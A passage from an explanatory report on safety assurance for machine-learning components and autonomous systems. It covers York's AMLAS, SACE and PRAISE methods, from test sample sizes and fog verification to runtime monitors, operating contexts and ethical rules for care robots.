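0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

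The testers therefore need 299 frames. A detector with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. If the testers plan to allow one false alarm, they need 473 frames.

Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the 299 frames that a camera records in about ten seconds, at 30 frames a second, may amount to little more than one test. Taking one frame from each of 299 separate journeys would come much closer to meeting the formula's assumption of independence. The journeys should also vary in weather, road and time of day as much as the car's normal use does.

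The required sample also grows quickly when errors must be rarer. To show with the same confidence that a car misses fewer than one stop sign in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent signs without a miss. Testing the 1% limit separately in each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 516,672 independent frames in total.

The team also cannot simply keep testing new models until one passes. If it tested twenty models, each with a true error rate of exactly 1%, on a fresh sample of 299 frames each time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass without an error. The verification log should therefore include the failed attempts.

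### Fog and the limits of proof

Testing covers only the images that someone tries. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. A common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the model's answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this can be hard to interpret. For example, an engineer who knows that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by 0.06 still knows little about how the model will perform in rain.

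Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, tried to make such results more useful by describing the change as haze, blur or contrast. For haze, their tool replaces each pixel x with

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, at ε = 0.5 each pixel is halfway to the colour of the haze, and at ε = 1 nothing else is visible.

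The tool has two ways to look for the haze level at which a classifier fails on a given image. The quicker one is a binary search, which tests a level of 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on whether the classifier failed, and continues until it has narrowed the failure point to a small interval. The slower one uses a solver called Marabou to check whether any level from zero up to a chosen limit makes a wrong label score at least as high as the right one. If Marabou proves that no such level exists, the classifier is safe from this kind of haze up to that limit for that image.

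Marabou and the binary search gave the same answers on 30 speed-limit signs and two small networks. They disagreed on a picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images. Marabou found that the network misclassified the truck as a car at ε = 0.0723. The network was correct again by 0.18 and wrong again at 0.365. The binary search found only the later failure, because the network was correct at 0.25 and the search tested no lower values.

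The haze tests also showed the danger of choosing a model by its performance on clear images. Without haze, the most accurate speed-sign model scored 98.8% and another scored 98.4%, but the second was more accurate once ε exceeded about 0.7.

Paterson and colleagues use the same method to explain how a team could verify the stop-sign detector. In their illustrative plot, the detector's mean average precision falls as the fog thickens and drops below the required 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5. If the car will never encounter fog that thick in normal use, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough.

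This argument needs a way to convert ε into something a driver or weather station could measure, such as visibility in metres. The formula also spreads haze evenly over the image, whereas real fog hides a distant sign more than a near one. Because the plot varies only fog, it cannot show how the detector performs when fog, glare and sign damage occur together.

A proof covers only the images that the team checked, so a new photograph of a stop sign needs a new proof. *DeepCert* deals with classifiers, so the team would need another technique to verify where the detector places its boxes. Formal methods also remain too slow for many of the networks that industry uses. In the speed-sign experiments, Paterson, Wu and colleagues applied them only to the two simplest networks, which classified 82% and 85% of clear images correctly.

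Proofs are more informative when a network has a few inputs with physical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers identified regions of the inputs where the system's network always advises a weak left turn. An engineer can relate such a region directly to a situation in the air.

The stage 5 pattern lets the team use tests, proofs or both to support the claim that the model meets a requirement (G5.1). If the team uses tests, it must also argue that the data and test equipment are good enough. If it uses proofs, it must justify how it translated the requirement into mathematics and show that the formal model represents the real one.

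### Stage 6: moving the model into the car

A model that passes its tests on a developer's computer may behave differently in a car. In stage 6, the team lists its assumptions about the car's hardware, software and surroundings in a deployment assumptions log. It then checks whether those assumptions hold and tests the installed component.

In the example, the car's hardware is exactly as planned, but its software differs from what the developers used. They built the model with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the car's small computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's weights (most of its parameters) less precisely to save space. Rounding the weights may make no difference to the detection of a large, clear sign but could lower the detector's confidence in a faint one below the cut-off. Paterson and colleagues therefore want the team to repeat the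 verification tests on the car's hardware. Comparing the results frame by frame would be wise, because a detector could lose some distant signs, gain some nearby ones and keep the same overall score.

Processing speed also matters. If the car's computer can process only 10 frames a second instead of 30, the detector gets about 58 chances to see each sign at 50 km/h, not 173. The team would then need to recheck any requirement it derived from the higher frame rate.

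Integration tests put the whole system through realistic scenarios, such as a roundabout or a lane change. The team can begin in simulation, then connect the real hardware to a simulated road, and then use a test track with experienced drivers. It can also use a shadow deployment, running the new system in the real environment while an established one stays in use. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often neglect sensor noise, such as stray reflections in lidar.

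Under the 2021 guidance, the team also predicts the component's errors and designs the rest of the system to tolerate them. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames and the system takes a majority vote over several. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five frames, the errors are not independent and voting does not help.

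In the pattern from Paterson and colleagues, three claims support the conclusion that the deployed component meets its allocated safety requirements (G6.1). The claims are that any differences from the expected hardware and software are harmless (G6.2), that the integration tests are sufficient (G6.3), and that any assumption that fails during the car's working life will be handled acceptably (G6.4). Test reports can support the first two, but G6.4 is a commitment about the future and depends on monitoring.

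### Monitoring without the right answers

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it runs, so that the system can switch to another component or a safer mode if performance falls. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that might make the safety requirements unsuitable, as happened with the prostate cancer system when clinical use revealed new hazards.

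The difficulty with online monitoring is that nobody labels the images as the car drives along. If the detector misses a stop sign, nothing in its output reveals the mistake. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, suggest several indirect checks:

- **Other sensors:** a moisture sensor could warn that the fog is thicker than the safety case allows.
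- **Location:** a 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway, so if GPS places the car on one, the detector has probably made a mistake.
- **Physical consistency:** a pedestrian cannot vanish or jump across the road between frames.
- **Warning signs:** frequent emergency stops, or frequent handovers to the driver, suggest that something is wrong.

Each check fails to account for certain situations. For example, motorways can have unusually low speed limits during roadworks, so a car that automatically dismissed a low-limit sign could endanger road workers.

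A monitor can also be a learned component. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a German speed-sign classifier that was 98% accurate on clear images. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 altered data sets with 102,750 images in total. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each set and labelled the set accordingly:

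| Classifier's accuracy | Number of data sets | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 15 | Normal driving |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limited top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Hand over to a person or stop |

They used these labels to train a second network to predict from an image which response was appropriate. It was right for 92% of the test images.

That figure may be too favourable. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the altered images before dividing them into training and test sets. Each photograph had 25 versions, so the training set would have contained other versions of almost every photograph in the test set. Both sets also contained the same 25 mixtures of haze and blur, so the experiment did not show how well the monitor would work with an unfamiliar mixture or in real weather. The thresholds are also illustrative, since they would let a car drive normally while misreading three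 signs in ten, which few people would accept.

A monitor that is right 92% of the time would still make more than two mistakes a second at 30 frames a second. Vardal and colleagues recognise that people may ignore or turn off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. They suggest giving a warning only after several high-risk images, which would reduce false alarms caused by isolated errors but slow the response to real danger.

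Most monitors report only whether the system has broken a limit. *CUBICS*, a 2026 paper on estimating the performance of safety-related components, criticises this approach because it gives no measure of confidence in the probability of failure. The monitor's estimate should also reflect any uncertainty about current conditions, such as whether it is raining.

### Keeping the safety case valid

When a team retrains a model, even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects. Picardi and colleagues observe that current practice would require the team to repeat all of AMLAS. They propose a process called transfer assurance, which takes less work because it reuses the parts of the safety case that the change has not affected.

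The process begins when the team first develops the component. The team goes through the assumptions, context and evidence in the safety case and identifies which changes would invalidate them. For instance, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, the system needs a monitor that can detect when a child is speaking.

When a monitor raises an alert or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may restrict the system instead of retraining it. If a car struggles in thick fog, for example, the team could keep it off the road on foggy days and narrow the scope of the safety case to match.

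If retraining is necessary, the developers may be able to freeze most of the network and adjust only a few layers. They would then check the new data and labels but keep their earlier evidence about the old ones. They should be more cautious about reusing old test results, because changing a few layers can alter the model's output for images it previously got right.

Other researchers are trying to update the argument itself while the system runs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses measurements from operation to raise or lower confidence in individual claims. It credits Denney and colleagues with the idea of a "dynamic safety case", and describes how Hawkins and Ryan Conmy systematically challenge a safety case to find out what needs monitoring. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025)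 links assumptions made during design to checks during operation, so that a failed check shows which part of the argument needs revision.

People still play an important part in these schemes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes ACR Assess-AI, a medical imaging programme that monitors AI tools across several healthcare facilities. Experts review what the automated monitoring finds and follow up possible problems. Transfer assurance also relies on people to judge how far a change has damaged the safety case.

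York has not yet worked out all the steps. In 2023, Picardi and colleagues had no method for assuring only part of an incrementally trained model, and no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to monitor whether requirements and verification evidence remain valid as an open question, and planned to extend AMLAS to cover a system's whole life.

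## Building the safety case for a whole autonomous system

An AMLAS safety case depends on assumption A1.1, that the system's engineers gave the learned component the right safety requirements. SACE is a method for arguing that this assumption holds and that the system as a whole is safe. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised it under the same title.

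Many of the examples in the guidance concern a robot that delivers small packages around an office. In one of them, the robot and a member of staff approach a corner from different corridors. Suppose that they first come into each other's view when they are 2 metres apart. The camera works, the detector recognises the person at once and the brakes respond as designed, but the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and cannot stop in time. No component has failed. The robot was going too fast for a blind corner, and tests of the detector would not have shown this. (The figures for the robot in this section are illustrations, not York's.)

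SACE has eight stages, which contain 31 activities.

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context assurance | Defines what the system will do on its own, and where |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios identification | Finds the decisions that could lead to harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept assurance | Specifies how the system must behave to stay safe |
| 4. Safety requirements assurance | Divides that behaviour into requirements for each level of the design |
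| 5. Design assurance | Chooses a design that can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures management | Looks for dangerous failures that the design could introduce |
| 7. Out of context operation assurance | Plans for the system leaving its operating context |
| 8. Verification assurance | Gathers evidence that the system meets its requirements |

The stages run alongside ordinary safety engineering, which would still deal with hazards such as a battery fire. SACE does not cover groups of cooperating robots or safety management once a system is in service.

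### The top-level argument

The safety case starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life (G0). Two claims support it:

- **G1:** the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context.
- **G7:** the system remains sufficiently safe when it is outside that context.

To support G1, the team argues that it has sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios (G3), because the system satisfies a safe operating concept written to deal with them (G4). The team then works down through the levels of the design, which Hawkins and colleagues call tiers. At each tier, the team must show that it has addressed every safety requirement in the design (G5) and managed any dangerous failures the design introduces (G6).

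Black squares on the diagram mark places where the author must also justify confidence in a document. One is attached to the list of hazardous scenarios, because mitigating every listed scenario achieves little if the list is badly incomplete.

When the team assigns a requirement to a component that uses machine learning, they can switch to AMLAS. The component's safety case then supports the claim that the system meets that requirement, and the SACE argument about how the team derived the requirement supports A1.1.

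McDermid and colleagues describe two more York methods that link SACE to AMLAS. SAUS (safety assurance of understanding in autonomous systems) is for finding errors in the system's understanding of the world. SADA (safety assurance of decision making in autonomous systems) is for finding decisions that would be undesirable even if that understanding were perfect, such as taking a blind corner at full speed.

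### Stage 1: describing the robot's world

The operating context has three parts. The autonomous capabilities are the tasks the system performs by itself. For example, the office robot carries packages but relies on a person to load and unload them. The operational domain model describes the surroundings, including the people and objects in them. The operating scenarios describe how events may unfold there, such as the meeting at the corner.

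Hawkins and colleagues want the model to include the material of walls and doors, because lidar may not detect translucent ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children separately from adults. But too much detail would make the analysis unmanageable.

### Stage 2: hazards without a fault

The team breaks each scenario into steps and finds the points at which the system must make a decision. For each decision, it compares what is true with what the system believes. This is part of the guidance's analysis of a robot following a planned path:

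| Object in the path | Robot believes there is one | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

In the top row, the robot perceives the object correctly but still hits it. Stopping can also be unsafe, since the robot might block a fire exit.

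Two possible facts, two beliefs and four decisions give 16 combinations, although some are impossible. Distinguishing wet floors from dry ones would double the total. The team also considers how severe the harm would be. In the guidance's example, a collision that would bruise an adult could break a small child's bones.

A hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and its decision. One for the robot might be "following a planned path, with a static object in the path, the robot maintains its speed and direction". Hawkins and colleagues leave out the robot's belief because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause of a hazardous scenario. Both full-speed collisions in the table therefore belong to the same scenario, although a better detector would prevent only one of them.

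### Stages 3 and 4: from safe behaviour to component requirements

The safe operating concept defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for the system's behaviour. SACE does not supply the definition, which is often contentious. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Law Commission public consultation in which none of three proposed standards for self-driving cars won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver.

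For the robot, the team could start with the distance available at the corner. Suppose the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, while the person keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second. If the robot's initial speed is v, the distance in metres that the two cover between them before it stops is

d = 0.5v + v²/2 + 1.4(0.5 + v)

The first two terms are the robot's reaction and braking distances, and the last is the distance the person walks. If the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, d is 4.7 metres, which exceeds the 2 metres available. At 0.5 metres per second, d is 1.8 metres. The safe operating concept could therefore include the requirement "When approaching a blind corner, the robot shall travel at no more than 0.5 metres per second." This requirement describes observable behaviour, as SACE recommends, and leaves open how the designers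 achieve it.

The concept may also define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which the system can continue after something goes wrong. In the guidance, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed to a safe place using its short-range sensors.

In Stage 4, the team divides these requirements among the parts of the system. It might allow 0.2 seconds of the robot's reaction time for detecting the person, 0.1 for deciding to stop and 0.2 for applying the brakes. It must also require that the robot's map mark every blind corner. Otherwise, the robot could reach a corner too fast even if the detector, planner and brakes all met their targets. The team must explain why the lower-level requirements together preserve the intent of the original, because linking them in a database does not show that they do.

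AMLAS can now begin with the requirement that the detector must recognise a person within 0.2 seconds after they come into view. If the only suitable camera is too slow, the team has to change the design and divide up the time again.

### Stage 5: backups, votes and monitors

Designers can make a system less dependent on its learned component by adding a simpler one. Suppose a robot uses a neural network to tell people from furniture. A separate circuit could read a laser scanner and cut the motor whenever anything comes too close. The circuit does not need to identify the object, so engineers can specify and test the circuit with conventional methods. If the network misclassifies a person as furniture, the circuit should still stop the robot, but it will also stop the robot unnecessarily for objects such as cardboard boxes.

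*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a design of this kind for a robot that inspects a nuclear environment. An independent safety system oversees the intelligent controller that handles routine operation. The researchers formally verified one safety function and integrated it into the robot, which shows that the approach can work for a single requirement. The nuclear robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* has a "safety wrapper" that adjusts the robot's speed according to whether the radiation level is green, amber or red.

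Another option is to use several versions of a component. In a recovery block, an adjudicator tests the output of one version and switches to another if the output fails the test. In N-version programming, all the versions produce an answer and the adjudicator chooses between them.

The choice of voting rule can matter a great deal. Suppose three obstacle detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of clear frames, and their errors are independent:

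| Robot stops when | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least two detectors report an obstacle | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Any detector reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 3% |

As with voting over several frames, the gains disappear if the errors coincide, as when all three detectors use lidar and miss the same glass door. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having different teams develop the components or giving each component a different specification, but warn that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. For example, networks trained on the same photographs are likely to make the same mistakes.

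A runtime monitor checks the system's behaviour against defined limits. Speed is simple to check because the monitor can compare a measurement with the limit. An image classifier is harder to check because, as with the stop-sign detector, nobody supplies the right answers while it runs. A monitor that could catch every miss would be a better detector, so the designers could use it in place of the original.

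Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, report the argument that complex systems must be checked while they run, because proving them safe at design time may be intractable. They list the design of a suitable oracle, the software testers' term for a source of correct answers, among the unresolved problems of such checks.

SACE requires designers to consider monitoring and recommends that monitors be independent of the components they check, though they may use the same inputs. For a classifier, sharing inputs is a serious weakness, since sunlight that blinds the camera would affect both the classifier and its monitor. Comparing two detectors that use different sensors is more promising. If they disagree, the robot can slow down without determining which one is right.

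### Stage 6: looking for failures in the design

A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to prohibit. To find such dangers, SACE adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an established technique in which analysts apply a list of guidewords to each part of a design. For an object detector, "less" might mean seeing fewer objects than are present, and "part of" might mean seeing only part of one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" to the list.

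In the office example, this analysis shows that the detector may miss translucent walls, so the designers propose adding a different type of sensor. They then have to repeat the analysis, because the new sensor may introduce new failures. If a design change is impractical, they could keep the robot out of areas with such walls.

### Stage 7: leaving the operating context

A system may leave its operating context because conditions change suddenly or because it does not detect the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then snow, and the robot cannot detect when it has crossed the boundary. Designers can set a cautious boundary and require the robot to stay in its "outside" mode for a minimum time, so that it does not switch rapidly between modes.

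A system has to measure some conditions indirectly. A car without a rain gauge might treat the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of excessive rain. This is acceptable if the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit.

The team also plans a minimum risk strategy for what the system should do when it is outside its defined operating context. Handing control to a person is often a poor choice. The guidance cites evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to regain stable steering, and a car at 70 mph would travel about 1.1 kilometres in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose their skills without practice.

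Suppose the office robot's context includes only dry floors, and a cleaner has just mopped the corridor. If the wet floor reduces the robot's braking to 0.3 metres per second every second, the robot and the person would together cover 3.7 metres before the robot stopped, even from the permitted speed of 0.5 metres per second. Slowing to 0.2 metres per second would reduce this to 1.8 metres. The strategy might be to continue at that speed to a parking bay. But the robot may recognise a wet floor too late if it relies on its wheels slipping, so the building's managers might also have to tell it when cleaning is under way.

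### Stage 8: verification and its 2026 revision

SACE allows either testing or formal verification alone, but advises using both. Testers could send the real robot round corners towards a moving dummy and use simulation to try many more combinations of speed and lighting. A proof could show that the speed controller never exceeds 0.5 metres per second in a marked zone, but it would not cover a corner missing from the map.

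Most of the changes in the 2026 edition concern this stage. The 2022 edition used one document, the verification log, both to justify the planned work and as evidence for most of the claims about it. The new edition separates the plan from the log, which records what the team actually did, who did it, and what went wrong. A reviewer can now compare the two and ask about any planned test that is missing. The revised pattern also adds claims that the team carried out its tests and proofs in a trustworthy manner. (Users should follow the new diagrams, because the text still gives the 2022 numbers for the two main claims.)

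Evidence can also go out of date. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models*, note that safety cases traditionally only refer to verification results, so changing the robot does not automatically trigger a new proof. They generate the evidence from a model of the robot's software as part of developing the safety case.

Other engineers have adapted SACE to particular projects. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) proposes a related method, SACRED, for trains still at the concept stage, so that developers can judge whether an idea is feasible before investing heavily in it. In *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2025), King and Nair combine SACE with model-based engineering on a defence demonstrator.

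### Can the operating context ever be complete?

The stage 1 pattern includes the claim that the operating context "completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation". A reviewer cannot take "completely" literally, because Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, and according to the University of York's guidance on operating scenarios, a complete definition will "rarely, if ever" be possible. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the team searched for scenarios well enough.

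In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins propose describing the context in broad categories first, such as moving and static objects, and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. They argue against trying to list every object with its size, colour and texture. Moisture, for instance, might matter because it makes the floor slippery or obscures a lens. The team cannot know which until it has chosen the tyres and the camera. Each design decision therefore leads to another round of analysis, which may add detail to the context or new restrictions on the robot.

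This directs effort towards the details that affect safety, but it depends on the analysts asking the right questions. A team that never thinks about glass will not add wall material to its model. Osborne and Hawkins offered the approach for review while still developing their own robot, so it has no record yet of finding hazards that other methods miss.

Field data provide a more independent check. SACE suggests comparing the listed scenarios with those that systems meet in operation, but does not specify how much data is enough. One option is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method based on the number of kinds of event seen exactly once. If a robot has had 10,000 encounters in corridors and 20 kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. At 500 encounters a day, the robot would meet a new kind about once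 a day.

The estimate depends on the office staying much the same and on how finely the team classifies encounters. It also does not measure how dangerous the new events will be. One might be an unfamiliar type of chair, and another a child crawling along the corridor. The circuit that stops the robot for any nearby object could deal with both if the laser scanner can detect them.

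## Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

The office delivery robot could meet every safety requirement in its SACE safety case and still record staff conversations all day. It would be safe, but the staff would have good reason to object.

Safety figures also don't always show who bears the risk. Suppose self-driving taxis cut a city's road injuries from 100 a year to 70. Injuries to passengers fall from 80 to 40, while injuries to pedestrians rise from 20 to 30. The roads are safer overall, but pedestrians, who may never use the taxis, are worse off.

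*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) treats safety as one part of ethics. It points out that autonomous systems replace people who both exercised judgement and controlled hazards. Most existing tools, such as fairness metrics and privacy techniques, deal with one value at a time, so they do not settle what to do when values conflict. The paper's argument pattern, PRAISE, combines these values in a single argument, which the BIG argument places above the system's safety case.

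### An ethical claim that people can challenge

GSN can express an ethical claim because its symbols do not depend on the subject of the argument. The top claim in PRAISE is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected by the system "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

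The definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly from T. M. Scanlon. Somebody will object to almost any system, so only a reasonable objection defeats the claim. A resident could reasonably object if their street had become more dangerous for no benefit, but not because they dislike the colour of the taxis.

A claim about justice sits directly below the top claim. The claim is that the system's benefits, its tolerable remaining risks and its tolerable constraints on human autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. An equitable distribution need not be equal, because the team must take account of existing injustices between groups.

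Three other principles supply the information for this judgement:

- **Beneficence (doing good):** the team identifies who benefits, how likely each benefit is and how much it matters to them. It needs evidence, because a hypothetical benefit cannot justify a real risk.
- **Non-maleficence (avoiding unjustified harm):** the team does the same for harms. These include injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination and lost income. Evidence from AMLAS belongs here.
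- **Respect for human autonomy:** the system must not manipulate or deceive people, and they should be able to give informed consent. It should also respond to considerations they would endorse. For example, a lone passenger at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People must also be able to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions.

The team records the results in three matrices. For the imagined robo-taxi service that Porter and colleagues use as their example, a simplified version might look like this:

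| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier, cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | Limited say over route and companions |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air | Injury, cameras filming them | No individual opt-out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | No say in the change |
| Operator | Revenue | Lawsuits, damaged reputation | None |

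Transparency supports all of these arguments. It covers both the system's outputs and the decisions people made while developing it. Porter and colleagues use four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice to judge whether the information is true, relevant, clear and given in the right amount.

### Who may bear the risk

The team next looks for unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea Porter and colleagues take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Any group that bears risk must receive some benefit, must be compensated if that benefit is minimal, and must not have its autonomy unduly constrained.

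The taxi drivers in the table fail the first test, so the operator could offer them retraining or other jobs. If pedestrians gain only slightly cleaner air and suffer ten more injuries a year, they need a larger benefit or a safer service. Porter and colleagues work on the assumption that a system should not go into use if its developers cannot remove such combinations.

The team must also check that the service does not entrench inequalities. For instance, it could make travel easier for most passengers but exclude disabled people, or make poorer residents travel further to reach affordable transport.

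Any remaining trade-offs go to a group that includes specialists from several disciplines and the people affected, or representatives they trust. The group uses reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. For example, someone might start with the principle that a service should go ahead if it reduces total injuries, but also judge that it would be wrong for the service to harm more pedestrians. They might then revise the principle to require that no group becomes worse off without compensation.

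In PRAISE, the group also considers technical, financial and legal facts, and proposes changes to the system or its surroundings. The group reaches equilibrium when nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise to endorse the result. For the taxis, agreement might depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reconsidering the service if the air gets worse.

The PRAISE procedure changes Rawls's method by ending when the parties agree, whereas his equilibrium depends on whether beliefs fit together. A tired residents' group could agree to something that conflicts with its principles, and a powerful operator could hold out against a fair result. Porter and colleagues want strong representation for the most vulnerable groups, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what the group could justify to everyone. They considered asking participants to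 imagine not knowing their own place in society, as Rawls proposed, but thought this less practical.

### The Turing Institute's bottom-up approach

Burr and Leslie (2021), of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a different approach. In *Ethical Assurance*, they argue that work on assuring machine learning has concentrated on too few goals. They cite the AMLAS guidance, which treats interpretability as a safety requirement only if it affects safety. But a patient might need an explanation to give informed consent, even if the explanation makes the treatment no safer.

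Burr and Leslie regard ethical principles as starting points for discussion. Respect for autonomy, for example, has different implications for a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps assess people with mental health disorders. The project team and the people affected therefore work out what a principle requires in their case, then build an argument, supported by evidence, that the project has met it. *Fair by design* (2024) applies this approach to fairness.

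PRAISE fixes the main claims in advance, and the team invites the people affected to help fill them in. Porter and colleagues call this a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods. Because the structure is fixed, the team must consider benefits, harms and autonomy together. A team using the Turing approach could build a convincing case for fairness without ever examining privacy, but it is freer to address concerns that the PRAISE template does not anticipate.

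The institute and York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy developed the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, a free, open-source tool for building these arguments. Users can assemble claims and evidence on screen, comment on individual elements, and publish their cases for others to adapt.

The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* lists four periods of project funding, alongside the institute's own continuing support:

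| Period | Source of funding |
|---|---|
| July 2021 to June 2022 | The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) |
| April to December 2023 | York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation |
| March to September 2024 | BRAID, another UKRI programme, for work on digital twins |
| From October 2024 | CVD-Net, a research council programme on digital twins of the cardiovascular system |

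York's grant paid for a project on digital healthcare. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) describes the project as a partnership with the Turing Institute and the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. York's centre also collaborated on the BRAID project.

The clearest example of the platform's use in 2026 is *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which uses the TEA method and platform to structure an assurance case for a digital twin of UK airspace. Researchers use the twin to train AI agents for air traffic control. The companion paper, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), explains that no comprehensive regulatory framework covers such models. The assurance case is evidence that the platform is useful for organising a technical argument, but it provides much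 less evidence about ethical arguments because its claim concerns the twin's accuracy.

### From principles to a rule about curtains

Neither approach is specific enough for a programmer to know exactly what a robot should do. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements, and suggest one that York researchers devised for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms.

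*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the method on a proposed robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras and voice recognition, can open and close the curtains, and can call a support team. It also uses machine learning to detect distress in the user's voice and face.

The process has five stages. In the first, the team and the people affected choose the relevant principles, which here are autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. In the second, they link each principle to something the robot can do. For example, following instructions is a practical way to respect autonomy, so they write a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks.

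In the third stage, they look for concerns and notice that the user may be undressed. In the fourth, they identify the conflict between autonomy and privacy and add an exception, which Townsend and colleagues call a defeater. In the fifth, they assess the new rule's effects and return to the third stage if it creates another concern. Here it does, because refusing the request could cause the user serious distress. The rule develops as follows:

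| Version of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user asks | Respects autonomy but may expose the user |
| Unless the user is undressed: then keep them closed and explain why | Protects privacy but overrides the user's wishes |
| Unless the user is also highly distressed: then open them | Avoids psychological harm but gives up privacy |

The final version gives psychological safety priority over privacy. Whether it works depends on the accuracy of the distress detector. Suppose undressed users make 1,000 requests and are highly distressed in 20 of them. If the detector recognises 90% of the distressed users and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the robot will open the curtains 67 times, including 49 times when the user is not highly distressed. (These figures are illustrative, not York's.) The ethical rule therefore places a demanding requirement on the detector, a learned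 component that the team would have to assure with AMLAS.

The team should also look for ways to avoid the trade-off. Townsend and colleagues suggest another exception that would let the robot open the curtains at night when the lights are off. Since the robot can control the lights, it could offer to turn them off first. During the day, it could offer the user a dressing gown.

### When two rules conflict

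In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) extend the process to checking the rules, building them into the system and verifying that it follows them. They want development to stop if no workable combination of rules and capabilities exists.

Their example is a home-care robot with two rules about emergencies. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for help within two minutes. If the user is lying on the floor, the robot must call within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth.

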